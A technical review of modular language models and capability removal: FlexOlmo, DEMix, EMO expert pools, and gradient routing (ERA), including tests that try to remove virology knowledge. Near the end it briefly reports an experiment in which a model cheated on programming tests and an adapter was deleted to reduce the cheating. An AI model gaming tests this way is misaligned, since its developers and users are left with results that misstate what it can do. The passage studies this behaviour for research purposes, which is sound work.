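All owners start from the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens of web text. Each owner turns it into a small MoE with two experts per layer, both copied from the public model's MLP. One expert and the attention layers stay frozen, while the other expert trains on the owner's data for 50 billion tokens. Every new expert learns to work with the same frozen expert and attention layers, which keeps separately trained experts compatible with each other.

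The router is also separable, with one vector $r_i$ for each expert $i$. The expert's score for a token with vector $x$ is $r_i\cdot x$. The vector $r_i$ starts as the average embedding of 1,000 documents from the owner's data, and the owner then trains it together with the expert. Stacking these expert vectors produces the router for the complete model, and deleting one vector and its expert removes that owner's contribution.

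There is a complication, because each expert has competed only with the public expert during training and must now compete with all the others. Shi and colleagues therefore give each new expert a negative bias $b_i$, so that it beats the public expert only if

$$r_i\cdot x+b_i>r_{\text{pub}}\cdot x.$$

Owners can also agree to a final tuning of the router on 5 billion tokens of public text, including documents chosen because they resemble the private data.

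The full model has eight experts and 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active when it uses four experts per token. Shi and colleagues simulated the owners with seven data sets, including news, code, mathematics and Reddit posts. The table shows some of the benchmark scores. In the second row, each domain's score comes from its own expert used as a stand-alone model, so the row has no overall average.

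| Model | Average | Mathematics | Code | News writing | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 42.4 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 | 47.8 |
| The domain's own expert | – | 53.1 | 21.0 | 77.7 | 67.5 |
| Branch-train-merge | 47.6 | 23.1 | 24.0 | 73.6 | 54.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 52.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 | 62.2 |

FlexOlmo's average is about 24% higher than the public model's. This does not match the 41% average improvement reported in the paper's abstract. FlexOlmo keeps most of the math expert's skill and combines skills well overall, though branch-train-merge did better on code.

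The anchor made a large difference in experiments with four experts. Without coordinated training, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8, not far above the public model's 36.9. With router tuning, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. An ordinary MoE with unrestricted access to the data scored 46.3 with the same training compute, which was enough to train on only half the data. It scored 51.5 with all the data and twice the compute. Keeping the data separate therefore seems to reduce performance little when training compute is fixed, although a developer with unrestricted access and more compute could do better.

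Shi and colleagues also tried the method on a stronger public model trained on 4 trillion tokens. With math and code experts added, it reached an average score of 52.8, compared with 49.8 for OLMo-2 7B, which was trained further from the same starting point with the same amount of training compute. FlexOlmo needed about 2.5 times as much compute to run.

### What an owner can withdraw or leak

Shi and colleagues tested withdrawal by removing the news expert. Performance fell on news writing and barely changed on unrelated tasks. FlexOlmo offers a stronger guarantee of removal than DEMix because training on the owner's text never updated the attention layers or any other expert. The optional router tuning uses only public documents, although a classifier trained on the private data helps select them.

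The guarantee covers a data set, not everything the model knows about its subject. Shi and colleagues filtered news articles out of the public model's training text, but it still scored 76.0 on news writing, only 4.7 points below the complete FlexOlmo. Removing the news expert cannot remove what the public model learned about news from other web pages. This may satisfy a publisher that wants to withdraw its articles, but it would not satisfy a developer who wants the model to know nothing about a subject.

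Owners also need to know whether someone could recover their documents from the weights they share. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the math data, prompted the model with the first 32 tokens of each, and generated ten continuations of 256 tokens. They counted a document as extracted if at least one continuation was nearly identical to the original (a similarity of 0.9 or more). The extraction rate was 1.6% for a stand-alone model trained on the math data and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the math expert included. It was 0.1% for the public model, which had not been trained on this data, presumably because some openings have predictable continuations. To check that the attack worked, they also tried it on a model deliberately overfitted to a small data set, and extracted 60% of the documents.

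Shi and colleagues suggest that these rates are probably an upper bound, since they considered the math set the smallest and trained its expert on the text three times. This is doubtful because their own statistics list 20.3 billion tokens of mathematics but only 9.9 billion of Reddit text, which 50 billion tokens of training would repeat about five times. For private or sensitive data, they recommend differentially private training, which limits how much any one document can influence the weights.

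### Small domains and incomplete labels

Assigning experts by label works best when every domain has plenty of text. Gururangan and colleagues assumed this and gave each domain an equal share of training. Roland and colleagues tested DEMix on children's stories, with 44 topics grouped into one large domain and four other topics given an expert each. They scored models by compute ratio, the fraction of its full training compute that an ordinary model needs to match the tested model's loss. The ratio should be close to 1 on topics to keep and much lower on topics to remove.

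DEMix scored 0.25 on the large domain, 0.18 on the small topics it was supposed to keep and 0.26 on those it was supposed to lose. Data filtering scored 0.96, 0.96 and 0.78 on the same three measures. After fine-tuning on the removed topics, DEMix rose only to 0.30, but the model was equally poor at everything, so this is not evidence of robust removal. Roland and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a shared core, which means each expert has to learn basic language for itself, and the small topics provide too little text for that. This explains the low scores on the small topics better than the low score on the large domain, whose expert saw most of the stories. That expert may have been too small, since all the experts were the same size. Their own method adds small modules to a large core that is always active, and it scored 0.94 on the large domain.

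Branch-train-merge and FlexOlmo avoid the problem by starting each expert from a model that has already learned the language from general text. But the model can also learn the domain from that text, as the news example shows, and labeling documents by source does not prevent this.

Missing labels cause a different failure. Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter DEMix model on children's stories, with one expert for stories that mention forests or trees and another for the rest. Forest stories made up 20% of the data, and any without a label went to the general expert. When all the labels were present, deleting the forest expert after training raised the loss on forest stories, as intended. If any labels were missing, the deletion lowered that loss, meaning the model predicted forest stories better without the expert assigned to them.

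This happens because the general expert trains on much more data. If half the forest stories have labels, the forest expert trains on 10% of the data and the general expert trains on the other 90%, including the unlabelled half of the forest stories. Deleting the forest expert sends all forest stories to an expert with far more training. Only one expert per layer processes each story, so the forest expert can't learn from the unlabelled forest stories. In gradient routing, the designated module also helps predict those stories, so it can absorb some of what the network learns from them.

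Developers can group text automatically when it has no domain labels. *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024) describes a version of branch-train-merge that finds its domains by clustering the text. But the clusters may not match the subject a developer wants to control. Virology, for example, could be spread across several of them. EMO also doesn't use domain labels, but it trains all its experts together.

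## Experts that specialise without domain labels

In an ordinary MoE, a router trained without domain labels mostly groups tokens by word class, although it could send each subject to its own experts. Wang and colleagues sorted the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents into 32 clusters, according to which experts the router scored highest. In a standard MoE, the top cluster for a health article was possessives and definite articles, which it shared with any other text that uses "the" or "your". The tokens of one document were scattered over many clusters, so a developer who keeps only a few experts will lose some that are used in almost every sentence.

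A more discriminating router does not necessarily make experts specialise by domain. *Beyond Magnitude* (2026) proposes scoring experts on how a token differs from a running average of the layer's token vectors. It reports stricter specialisation as a result, but the specialisation is syntactic.

### Whether experts have subjects at all

Several developers have nevertheless reported that text from different domains activates different experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain such patterns by the geometry of the model's representations. A router multiplies a token's vector $h$ by a matrix $R$ to get one score per expert, so the scores of two tokens differ by

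$$Rh_1-Rh_2=R(h_1-h_2).$$

Tokens with nearly the same vector therefore get nearly the same scores and go to the same experts. Tokens with very different vectors may also share experts, because $R$ can turn a large difference between vectors into a small difference between scores. On this account, specialisation comes from how the rest of the network arranges its representations, and the router adds little.

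The differences between domains are still real. In five models, texts with similar average vectors used similar experts, and two texts from the same collection usually had more similar vectors than a web page and a mathematical text did. The pattern does not hold for individual texts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick used three MoEs to measure expert use on 60 reasoning models' solutions to 30 mathematics competition problems. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, about the same share as one model's solutions to two different problems.

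The experts a model uses can also change when it moves from reading a prompt to writing an answer. In the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b, an openly available model from OpenAI, the researchers kept only the 12 most-used of 32 experts. The loss on prompts rose by less than 10%, but the loss rose substantially when they included the answers. An ablation test that uses only prompts could therefore miss most of what an expert does.

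Zhou, Zheng and colleagues tried to settle the dispute by examining the neurons inside the experts (*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, 2026). For each domain, they ranked neurons by how much they contributed to the layer's output, including the router's weight for the expert, and selected the top 6.25%. The selected neurons overlapped by 58–74% between two text samples from the same domain, but by only 15–24% between samples from different domains. Random selection would give an overlap of about 6%.

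On average, 13–23% of the experts held 66–83% of the neurons selected for one domain alone. The router also sent these experts more text from that domain than from others. An expert can evidently favour one subject and still process text on others, which would explain why both sides of the dispute found support. But only 28–40% of the neurons selected for a domain were exclusive to it, so deleting all the selected neurons would probably harm performance on other text too. The true overlap between subjects may be smaller, because the researchers counted multiple-choice questions and ordinary text on the same subject as separate groups.

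### Removing the apparent specialists

Routing patterns do not establish which experts a model depends on. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested this dependence by removing experts from Command A+, an openly available MoE with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. For each of three languages and three skills, they chose the 16 experts that the router used most disproportionately, fixing these groups before removing any experts. A group counted as a module if removing it raised loss on its own text more than removing 16 random experts did, and raised loss on every other text by at most a third as much as on its own. They compared languages only with languages and skills only with skills. The figures are increases in loss.

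| Experts removed | Own text | Upper range for random experts | Worst effect on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general reasoning) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – |

Arabic, Spanish and mathematics met the criterion on the raw figures, Spanish by only 0.002. After Salomone and colleagues allowed for sampling error, only Arabic still met it. The result for mathematics also depended on the measure used. Removing the mathematics experts lowered accuracy by 16 points on 25 mathematics problems and by 11 points on 80 general questions, although both samples were small.

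The researchers suggest that Arabic stands out because its script and vocabulary are distinctive, whereas mathematics, code and general reasoning share computation. A developer who wants to remove a skill would face the harder case, where computation is shared. They tested only one model this way and do not claim a general rate, but the result shows that an ordinary MoE can have experts that matter for a subject without having a removable module for it.

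### Rewarding decisive routing

One way to get more specialised experts is to change the penalty that spreads tokens across them. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, trained an MoE to maximise the mutual information between tokens and experts,

$$H(m)-\frac1T\sum_{x}H(m\mid x),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the batch. The first term is the entropy of average expert use, which is highest when all experts get equal use. The second is the average entropy of the router's choice for a single token, which is lowest when the router is certain. With two experts, a router that gives both of them a probability of one half for every token balances the load perfectly but scores 0 bits. A router that sends half of the tokens to each expert with certainty scores 1 bit.

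The objective includes no information about subjects or documents, so the second router would score just as well if it divided tokens by word class. In practice, though, expert use differed more between domains than in a comparison model with a standard load-balancing loss, and benchmark scores were similar.

Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 15 billion tokens of Python, with another penalty that pushed it to use fewer experts. They could then remove 40–50% of the parameters without lowering its score on a programming test. They compared this with removing whole layers, but not with pruning the standard MoE, so the result does not show that the mutual-information objective made the pruning possible. The fine-tuning may also have moved programming ability into the experts that remained.

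Their experiments with new experts showed that freezing an expert's weights protects its knowledge only if the router continues to use it. They added experts for Vietnamese and trained them on Vietnamese text alone, leaving the old experts and the old part of the router unchanged. Accuracy on factual questions rose from 58.4% to 68.0% in Vietnamese but fell from 80.9% to 74.5% in English, because the router could now send English tokens to the new experts. A penalty on the new experts' router weights reduced the English loss to 2.2 points but cut the Vietnamese gain to 4.6 points.

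### Giving each document a pool of experts

EMO, which the research institute Ai2 released in May 2026, uses document boundaries to make experts specialise. A document usually stays on one subject, so Wang and colleagues require all its tokens to choose from the same limited pool of experts. This avoids the cost of domain labels and the need for a fixed list of domains.

Let $p_{t,i}$ be the router's probability for expert $i$ on token $t$. During training, EMO averages these probabilities over the document's $T$ tokens,

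$$\bar p_i=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_{t,i},$$

and the $d$ experts with the highest averages form the pool. For each token, it sets the probabilities outside the pool to zero, rescales the rest to add up to one, and uses the $k$ experts with the highest values.

A document of two tokens illustrates the rule, with four experts, $k=2$ and $d=2$.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
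| Token 1, router's probabilities | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Token 2, router's probabilities | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Document average | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Token 1 within the pool | 0.83 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Token 2 within the pool | 0.14 | 0 | 0.86 | 0 |

The pool consists of experts 1 and 3. Without it, token 1 would have used experts 1 and 2, and token 2 would have used experts 3 and 2. Expert 2 ranked second for both tokens, but its average was not among the two highest, so it is excluded and learns nothing from this document. Experts 1 and 3 learn from both tokens. Over many documents, experts that share pools can adapt to the same kinds of text.

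### Balancing the load and varying the pool

The usual load-balancing penalty works against this rule. It is $N\sum_i f_i\bar p_i$, where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of token assignments that go to expert $i$ and $\bar p_i$ is that expert's average probability. Perfectly even use gives a value of 1. Suppose a document uses 32 of 128 experts evenly and gives the others no probability. Calculated on that document alone, the penalty is

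$$128\times32\times\tfrac1{32}\times\tfrac1{32}=4,$$

so training pushes the document's tokens towards the other 96 experts. If $f_i$ instead covers four equally long documents whose pools include all 128 experts between them, the value is 1 and this pressure disappears.

Many developers compute the load-balancing penalty on a micro-batch, which may contain only a few documents. Wang and colleagues instead combine the counts from all the micro-batches that their processors handle in parallel. Each document can then keep to its pool of experts while the combined documents use every expert. Training was unstable when they balanced each micro-batch separately.

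Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a possible explanation of why small batches also harm specialisation in ordinary MoEs. If all the vectors in a batch share a component $\mu$, it pushes every token towards the same experts. In a simplified model, they prove that load balancing makes $R\mu$ nearly equal for all experts, so $\mu$ has little effect on which experts are chosen. With small batches, $\mu$ changes from one batch to the next, so the router may keep suppressing different directions and never settle on the informative ones.

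EMO also draws the pool size $d$ at random between 8 and 128 during training. Results from smaller trial models show why. The table gives their accuracy in per cent on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, without fine-tuning, by the number of experts kept.

| Pool size in training | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 | 29.6 | 34.4 | 36.6 | 35.6 | 33.6 |
| Random, 8 to 128 | 33.7 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.7 | 38.1 |

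The model with a fixed pool did worse with all its experts than with 32, presumably because it had never learned to combine more than 32 in one document. The model with a random pool did better at every size, including 32.

Both trial models also had a shared expert that processed every token, though the case for including one is weaker. With the pool size fixed at 32, adding a shared expert raised the full model's accuracy from 31.9% to 33.6%, but lowered the accuracy of every smaller subset by 0.4 to 0.9 points before fine-tuning. Whatever the shared expert learns about a subject also stays in the model when a developer removes that subject's experts.

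### Running the model on a fraction of its experts

Wang and colleagues trained the main 14-billion-parameter EMO model on 1 trillion tokens and compared it with a standard MoE of the same size and training data. With all experts available, EMO scored slightly lower on four of the five groups of benchmarks, although they describe the two models as matching. The restriction therefore appears to reduce performance slightly even when the model keeps all its experts.

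The researchers chose each subset by running a small set of examples from the task through the model and keeping the experts that the router used most. With 25% of the experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy and the standard MoE lost about 10. With 12.5%, the losses were about 3 and 15 points. A single example was enough to choose a good subset if the prompt included several worked questions. Easy-EP, a more sophisticated selection method, improved the standard MoE's accuracy with larger subsets, but the model's accuracy still fell sharply as the subsets shrank.

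When reduced to eight experts per layer, the standard MoE answered one school arithmetic problem with a long string of repeated numbers. EMO with eight experts wrote coherent working for three published examples, but got two of them wrong.

After a shorter training run of 130 billion tokens, EMO's 32-expert subsets also matched or beat a 32-expert MoE trained from scratch, and its 8-expert subsets matched or beat a dense model of the same size. The small models did better only on the miscellaneous category of MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro. A subset chosen for one kind of text seems to lack the breadth that such questions require.

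EMO's clusters correspond to subjects such as health, news reporting and US politics, and most tokens from a document fall into the same cluster. The first tokens of documents form their own cluster because the model has no context at that point. The routing usually follows the document's pattern from the second token onwards.

### Adding the structure later

Applying the pool rule near the end of training could make existing MoEs easier to divide. The researchers tested this by applying the rule to their standard MoE only for a final 50 billion tokens. Without fine-tuning, that model's MMLU score fell by 3.5 points when they reduced it from 128 experts to 32, compared with 1.4 for EMO. With eight experts, it fell by 10.2 points, compared with 6.7. The late change evidently produced some modularity, but less than using the rule from the start.

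Zhou and colleagues found a similar difference between early and late training in other MoEs. The ranking of neurons by importance kept changing during pretraining, even when the ranking of whole experts looked stable, but barely changed during post-training. They studied ordinary post-training, so their result does not show how much a rule designed to reorganise the experts could change them.

Fine-tuning some of EMO's experts separately has been only partly successful. When Wang and colleagues put 32 fine-tuned experts back into the full model, the model improved but did not match those experts on their own. This may be because the router could again send tokens to the 96 experts that had not been fine-tuned. If so, updating a module would also require retraining the router, making the update less independent.

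### Whether a subject can be removed

EMO suggests switching off experts associated with gambling or adult content in applications for children, or restricting access to biomedical experts. Its experiments don't show whether this would work, because they only test experts in isolation. None of them deletes a subject's experts and measures what the remaining ones can still do.

Two of the researchers' results are consistent with localised knowledge but do not establish it. Small random subsets of experts soon fell to chance accuracy, so the choice of experts matters. They also take the poor results on miscellaneous questions as evidence that groups of experts have localised capabilities. But a random subset of eight experts is a much smaller model than the 96 experts that would remain after removing 32 biology experts.

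The training rule makes it likely that some knowledge of a domain remains outside the experts that the router uses most for it. When $d$ is drawn uniformly between 8 and 128, the average pool contains 68 experts, more than half of those in a layer. Each token uses only eight, but different tokens in a biology document can update many experts outside the 32 that the router uses most. They also update the attention layers and the shared expert. A news report about a vaccine may also train a pool of mostly news experts on some of the same biology.

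Jin and colleagues move hazardous knowledge into new experts after pretraining, which gives a developer a specific group to delete. EMO has no designated group, so the developer must use routing to infer which experts to delete, and routing was a poor guide to selective removal in Command A+. That result may not carry over to EMO, because its training encourages experts to specialise by document. Ai2 has released the weights of both EMO and the matched standard MoE, so other researchers could run the missing ablation and relearning tests without pretraining either model again. A comparison with data filtering would still require a new pretraining run.

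## Gradient routing: choosing which parameters an example may change

In DEMix, the label on a training text determines which expert processes it. In gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, the whole network processes every example, and the label determines only which parameters the example can update.

Cloud and colleagues let the network learn an unwanted skill and try to control which parameters change as it does so. A developer could instead penalise the network whenever it shows the skill, but the network might then keep the skill and stop showing it only where the penalty applies.

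### Masking the backward pass

Backpropagation treats a network as a graph of computations. Let $v$ be one node, such as the output of a neuron, and let its children be the nodes that take $v$ as an input. Since $v$ affects the loss only through its children, the chain rule adds up their contributions. Gradient routing multiplies each contribution by a weight $\alpha$ that depends on the training example:

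$$\delta_v=\sum_{u}\alpha_{v\to u}\,\delta_u\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

Here $\delta_v$ is the gradient of the loss that reaches node $v$ for the current example, and the sum runs over the children $u$ of $v$. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. A weight of 0 blocks the gradient along its connection, and a weight between 0 and 1 weakens it. A negative weight reverses the gradient, so the parameters behind the connection move in the direction that makes the prediction worse.

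Storing a separate gradient weight for every example and connection would take a lot of memory, so in practice Cloud and colleagues use a few masks, such as one for the forget set and one for the retain set, and apply them at a few layers. This adds negligible computation compared with the network's matrix multiplications.

The code relies on a stop-gradient, an operation that passes a number on unchanged but makes backpropagation treat it as a constant. If a layer outputs $h$ and the mask is $m$, the next layer receives

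$$m\,h+(1-m)\,\mathrm{stopgrad}(h).$$

The two coefficients add up to 1, so the next layer always receives $h$. Gradients flow back only through the first term, which multiplies them by $m$. With $h=3$ and $m=0.25$, the terms are 0.75 and 2.25, so the next layer still receives 3, but the parameters that produced $h$ receive a quarter of their usual gradient.

The mask therefore doesn't change the predictions that a given set of parameters produces. The finished network needs no labels or router, and the reserved part contributes to predictions on all kinds of text during training.

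### Splitting a code for handwritten digits

Cloud and colleagues first tested whether routing could separate two sets of digits when every image had a label. An autoencoder trained on one half of the digits can also reconstruct the other half. They trained an autoencoder that compresses each image into a code of 32 numbers. Images of 0–4 could update the encoder only through the first 16 numbers, and images of 5–9 only through the last 16. They also added an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in the code, and a penalty on any correlation between the code's two halves.

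To check the result, they trained extra decoders, which they call certificates. Each certificate is trained to reconstruct all ten digits from only one half of the code, while the encoder stays fixed. If the main decoder can draw a 3 and the certificate can't, the certificate's half of the code lacks the information needed to draw a 3, at least in a form that the certificate could learn to use. This is a stricter test than ablation because the certificate is trained to recover what should be missing.

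The table gives the certificate's average error per pixel when it used the last 16 numbers, which should hold only 5–9.

| Training of the autoencoder | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| The same, but all digits update this half, with a stronger L1 penalty on it | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Routing without penalties, separate main decoders for 0–4 and 5–9 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
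| Only 5–9 in training, no routing or penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Only 5–9 in training, L1 penalty, no routing | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| All digits, penalties, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |

With routing and penalties, the certificate produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Routing alone did not separate the two sets of digits. With separate main decoders and no penalties, the certificate could reconstruct all the digits, and with a single main decoder it failed on both sets.

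The fourth and fifth rows show how much the L1 penalty matters. Without it, a decoder could learn to draw a 3 even from the code of an encoder that had never been trained on one. The penalty forced the encoder to discard information that 5–9 did not need. Routing's contribution was to achieve the split inside a single network that handles all ten digits.

The result also depended on details of the set-up, including not rotating or otherwise varying the training images. In a similar test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the features split in the same way but the classifier became considerably less accurate. Brief checks suggested that the routing, not the penalty, reduced the accuracy.

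### One dimension for California

In the next experiment, Cloud and colleagues labeled a single token, " California". They trained a 303-million-parameter language model on educational web text and reserved one entry of the residual stream. Wherever " California" was the next token, they blocked the gradient through every other entry in layers 6 to 18. Within those layers, learning to predict " California" could therefore change only the weights that write to the reserved entry.

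After training, they ranked all tokens by how closely their output vectors aligned with this entry. " California" came first, followed by other spellings of it and then Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Arizona. Sacramento and "Los" were also in the top ten. None of these other tokens had been routed, so the entry had come to represent more than the token it was reserved for.

Subtracting 30 from the entry partway through the network was enough to steer the text. Cloud and colleagues publish five steered samples, four of which mention California. One of those four describes California wine as the third largest industry in Florida. The fifth sample is about the nervous system and mentions no state.

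This shows that a developer can choose in advance where a concept will be represented. The concept may also be represented elsewhere, which the experiment could not rule out because it tested steering, not removal. The breadth of the effect could also be a disadvantage, since deleting an entry that also represents Oregon and Texas would probably harm predictions about them.

### Expand, Route, Ablate

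For removal, Cloud and colleagues returned to the 28-million-parameter model of children's stories on which DEMix failed when labels were missing. The forest stories were again the forget set. Their procedure, called Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA), has three steps:

1. **Expand.** Add 64 new MLP neurons to each of the first five layers.
2. **Route.** Train the model from scratch. On selected tokens in labelled forest stories, the new neurons learn as usual, while the original neurons in those layers learn less or receive a reversed gradient. On all other text, every neuron learns as usual.
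3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then repair the model with a few steps of fine-tuning on 64 retain stories.

The gradient weight for the original neurons depends on how typical a token is of forest stories. It is −0.75 for "tree", which appears only in the forget set, and 1 for "room", with "bird" in between. The masks act only on MLP neurons in the first five layers, so every forest story still updates the attention layers and the last three MLP layers.

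Cloud and colleagues compared ERA with data filtering, RMU and DEMix while varying the share of forest stories that were labelled. All the methods treated unlabelled forest stories as part of the retain set. They measured the loss on forest stories after removal and again after fine-tuning on 64 forest stories.

When any labels were missing, ERA raised the forest loss more than the other methods, before and after fine-tuning. These included filtering, which trains on all the forest stories that the labels miss. A control model with the same extra neurons but no routing barely changed when those neurons were deleted, so the effect came from the routing.

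With complete labels, ERA had no such advantage. RMU produced the highest forest loss at first, but fine-tuning undid most of it. Filtering was the most robust method. After fine-tuning, ERA had a higher forest loss than RMU, but partly because ERA had made the model worse in general. Once Cloud and colleagues corrected for this, the two methods were about equally robust. Applying RMU after ERA worked better than either alone.

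ERA also raised the loss on the retain set, and the increase grew with the share of data routed. When a story prompt mentioned a big oak tree, the filtered model wrote fluently but showed no knowledge of trees: "He was very shiny and bright, and his name was Bob." The ERA model continued with "So one day it got a yummy." and stayed incoherent. It also wrote some broken sentences in response to a prompt about a kind girl, which should have been unaffected. At least some of its higher loss on forest stories therefore came from damage to its general writing ability rather than from forgetting.

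### The virology test

Cloud and colleagues then tried to remove virology from a model with 700 million parameters. They trained it on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text and roughly half of the WMDP-Bio forget set, a collection of biology papers. They chose 20 tokens, including "COVID", "RNA", "virus" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers.

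After training, they deleted these neurons and repaired the model on about 4 million tokens of web text. They then fine-tuned it for 20 steps on two of the biology papers and recorded the lowest loss it reached on other papers from the collection. The table gives the losses, with the change from the intact model in brackets.

| Test text | Intact model | After ablation | After repair and retraining |
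|---|---|---|---|
| Virology papers | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| Virology papers, without the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |

The model fails the ordinary ablation test, because deleting the neurons harmed its predictions on general text more than on virology. The neurons must therefore have contributed a lot to predicting general text. Only the last column, which gives the results after repair, supports localisation. The probability the model gave to the correct next token was then typically about 17% below its original level on virology papers and about 3% below it on web text. The difference remained when the researchers left out the 20 routed tokens, so the model had not simply learned to avoid those words.

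In an online discussion of the results, a reader objected that the comparison was unfair because retraining had used thousands of different passages of general text but only two virology papers, repeated many times. The researchers agreed and retrained the ablated model on its original mixture of training data, which includes some of the biology papers. Across 12 runs, the loss on web text returned almost to its original level, but the loss on virology remained about 0.1 higher. This is better evidence, but the comparison is still uneven because most of that mixture is general web text.

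The test also lacks a filtered model as a baseline. Repair and retraining reversed about 89% of the damage to virology, and the remaining 0.182 could represent most of the model's specialist knowledge or a small part of it. Routing seems to have had some selective effect on virology, but the test does not show that the model lost the capability.

### Why unlabelled examples might follow the labelled ones

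ERA did better than filtering with incomplete labels even though the unlabelled forest stories could update every parameter. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a hypothesis they call absorption, which has three steps:

1. Routing some labelled data to a module creates features there that are useful for a broader task.
2. Those features also take part in predictions on related data without labels, and reduce the errors on it.
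3. With less error left to correct, the rest of the network does not learn the same features.

DEMix fails at the second step, because its forest expert never processes the unlabelled stories.

An invented example, far simpler than any real network, shows how much this mechanism can achieve. The network predicts $a+b$, where $b$ is the module and $a$ is everything else. Both start at 0, and the right answer is always 1. Half of the examples have labels and update only $b$, while the other half update both parameters. If the error is $e=1-a-b$, the average step is proportional to

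$$\Delta a=\tfrac12 e,\qquad \Delta b=\tfrac12 e+\tfrac12 e=e.$$

The module learns twice as fast, so training ends with $a=\tfrac13$ and $b=\tfrac23$. Deleting $b$ leaves a third of the feature. With filtering, a network would train only on the unlabelled half and still learn the whole feature.

Small changes to the example make a large difference to what remains.

| Version of the example | Share left after deleting $b$ |
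|---|---|
| No labels at all | 50% |
| Half the examples labelled | 33% |
| Half labelled, and labelled examples push $a$ backwards with weight −0.75 | 11% |
| Half labelled, and the prediction is $a_1a_2+b_1b_2$, with all four parameters starting at 0.01 | 1% |

The first row shows that some of the feature would end up in $b$ by chance. In a real network, the module is much smaller than the rest, so less of the feature would end up there by chance. With nine parameters like $a$, one $b$, and half the labels, 82% of the feature would be outside the module.

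The last version behaves differently because it has two layers. Each parameter's gradient is proportional to the size of its partner, so larger pairs learn faster. A small early advantage for the module therefore grows until little is left for the other parameters to learn. With nine competing pairs, about 9% of the feature remains outside the module, compared with 82% in the one-layer case. Strong absorption by a small module seems to require this kind of self-reinforcement. Cloud and colleagues suggest that absorption may amplify the features that cause it, and Shilov and colleagues later looked for signs of this in the size of the gradients.

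The third row suggests another explanation for ERA's success. A reversed gradient makes the original neurons worse at predicting "tree", which counteracts what they learn from unlabelled stories. ERA would then do better than filtering even if there were little absorption. Cloud and colleagues were concerned that the old and new neurons might similarly counteract each other. In preliminary measurements, ERA models had a higher loss than the filtered model on forest-story tokens that had not been routed, but a lower loss on the routed ones. This is the opposite of what they would expect if the method merely suppressed the routed tokens. In the virology test, the reversed weight was only −0.00000005, so it can't have had much effect there.

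Cloud and colleagues count four results as evidence for absorption: the states that clustered around California, the stories with partial labels, the virology tokens outside the chosen 20, and a reinforcement-learning agent in a small grid world that needed few labels. The stories provide the most direct evidence because their labels were missing at random and routing could be compared with filtering. All four show that the effects of routing spread beyond the labelled data, but in these experiments the researchers did not track a feature through training to see whether the rest of the network stops learning it once the module has learned it.

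Theory has so far covered an easier case, in which the text to be forgotten is always routed. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) analyses a simplified form of gradient masking by comparing a network trained on a particular repeated text with one that saw the same data in the same order, except for that text. The analysis does not cover what happens when some forget data has no label.

The web post *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* points out that both Cloud and colleagues and Shilov and colleagues varied how many forget labels were missing, but not how many harmless examples had a forget label by mistake. The invented example also applies to a harmless feature. If half of that feature's examples had a forget label by mistake, deleting $b$ would remove two thirds of a skill that the developer wanted to keep.

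The post also reports an attempt to produce absorption without labels. A language model learned to solve programming problems with two adapters, one of which was initialized to point towards cheating on the tests. Deleting that adapter lowered the rate of cheating from 0.529 to 0.195. But in a control run with the starting directions reversed, the rate after deletion was 0.22, so much of the drop may come from deleting half of the trained weights, regardless of what they had absorbed.

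### Tuning and lost performance

Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on which data a developer routes, where it goes and how strong the masks are. They compare making these choices to designing a network's architecture, guided mainly by small experiments and intuition. For example, the module needs enough capacity for the data routed to it, and training should prepare the model for the module's removal. When they routed forget data to attention heads instead of MLP neurons, ablation greatly worsened performance on the retain set.

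This sensitivity makes tuning ERA compute-intensive, because each new setting requires training another model from scratch. The researchers also tried using ERA to fine-tune an already trained model, which would have taken much less compute, but they could not get it to work. They suspect that it is too late to reorganise a network once it has learned a way to represent concepts.

In reply to the objection about lost performance, the researchers mainly argued that they should have masked the gradients of parameters instead of activations. Stopping a gradient at an activation also keeps it from reaching the earlier layers behind it, so those layers learn without taking account of how they affect the output through the masked part. Masking parameter gradients restricts only which weights change, and the researchers expected this to do less damage. They also proposed sometimes training the model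 with the module already switched off. One of them put the chance of finding a configuration with much more stable localisation and less damage at about 40%, and thought that colleagues would put it lower. Shilov and colleagues later adopted both changes.

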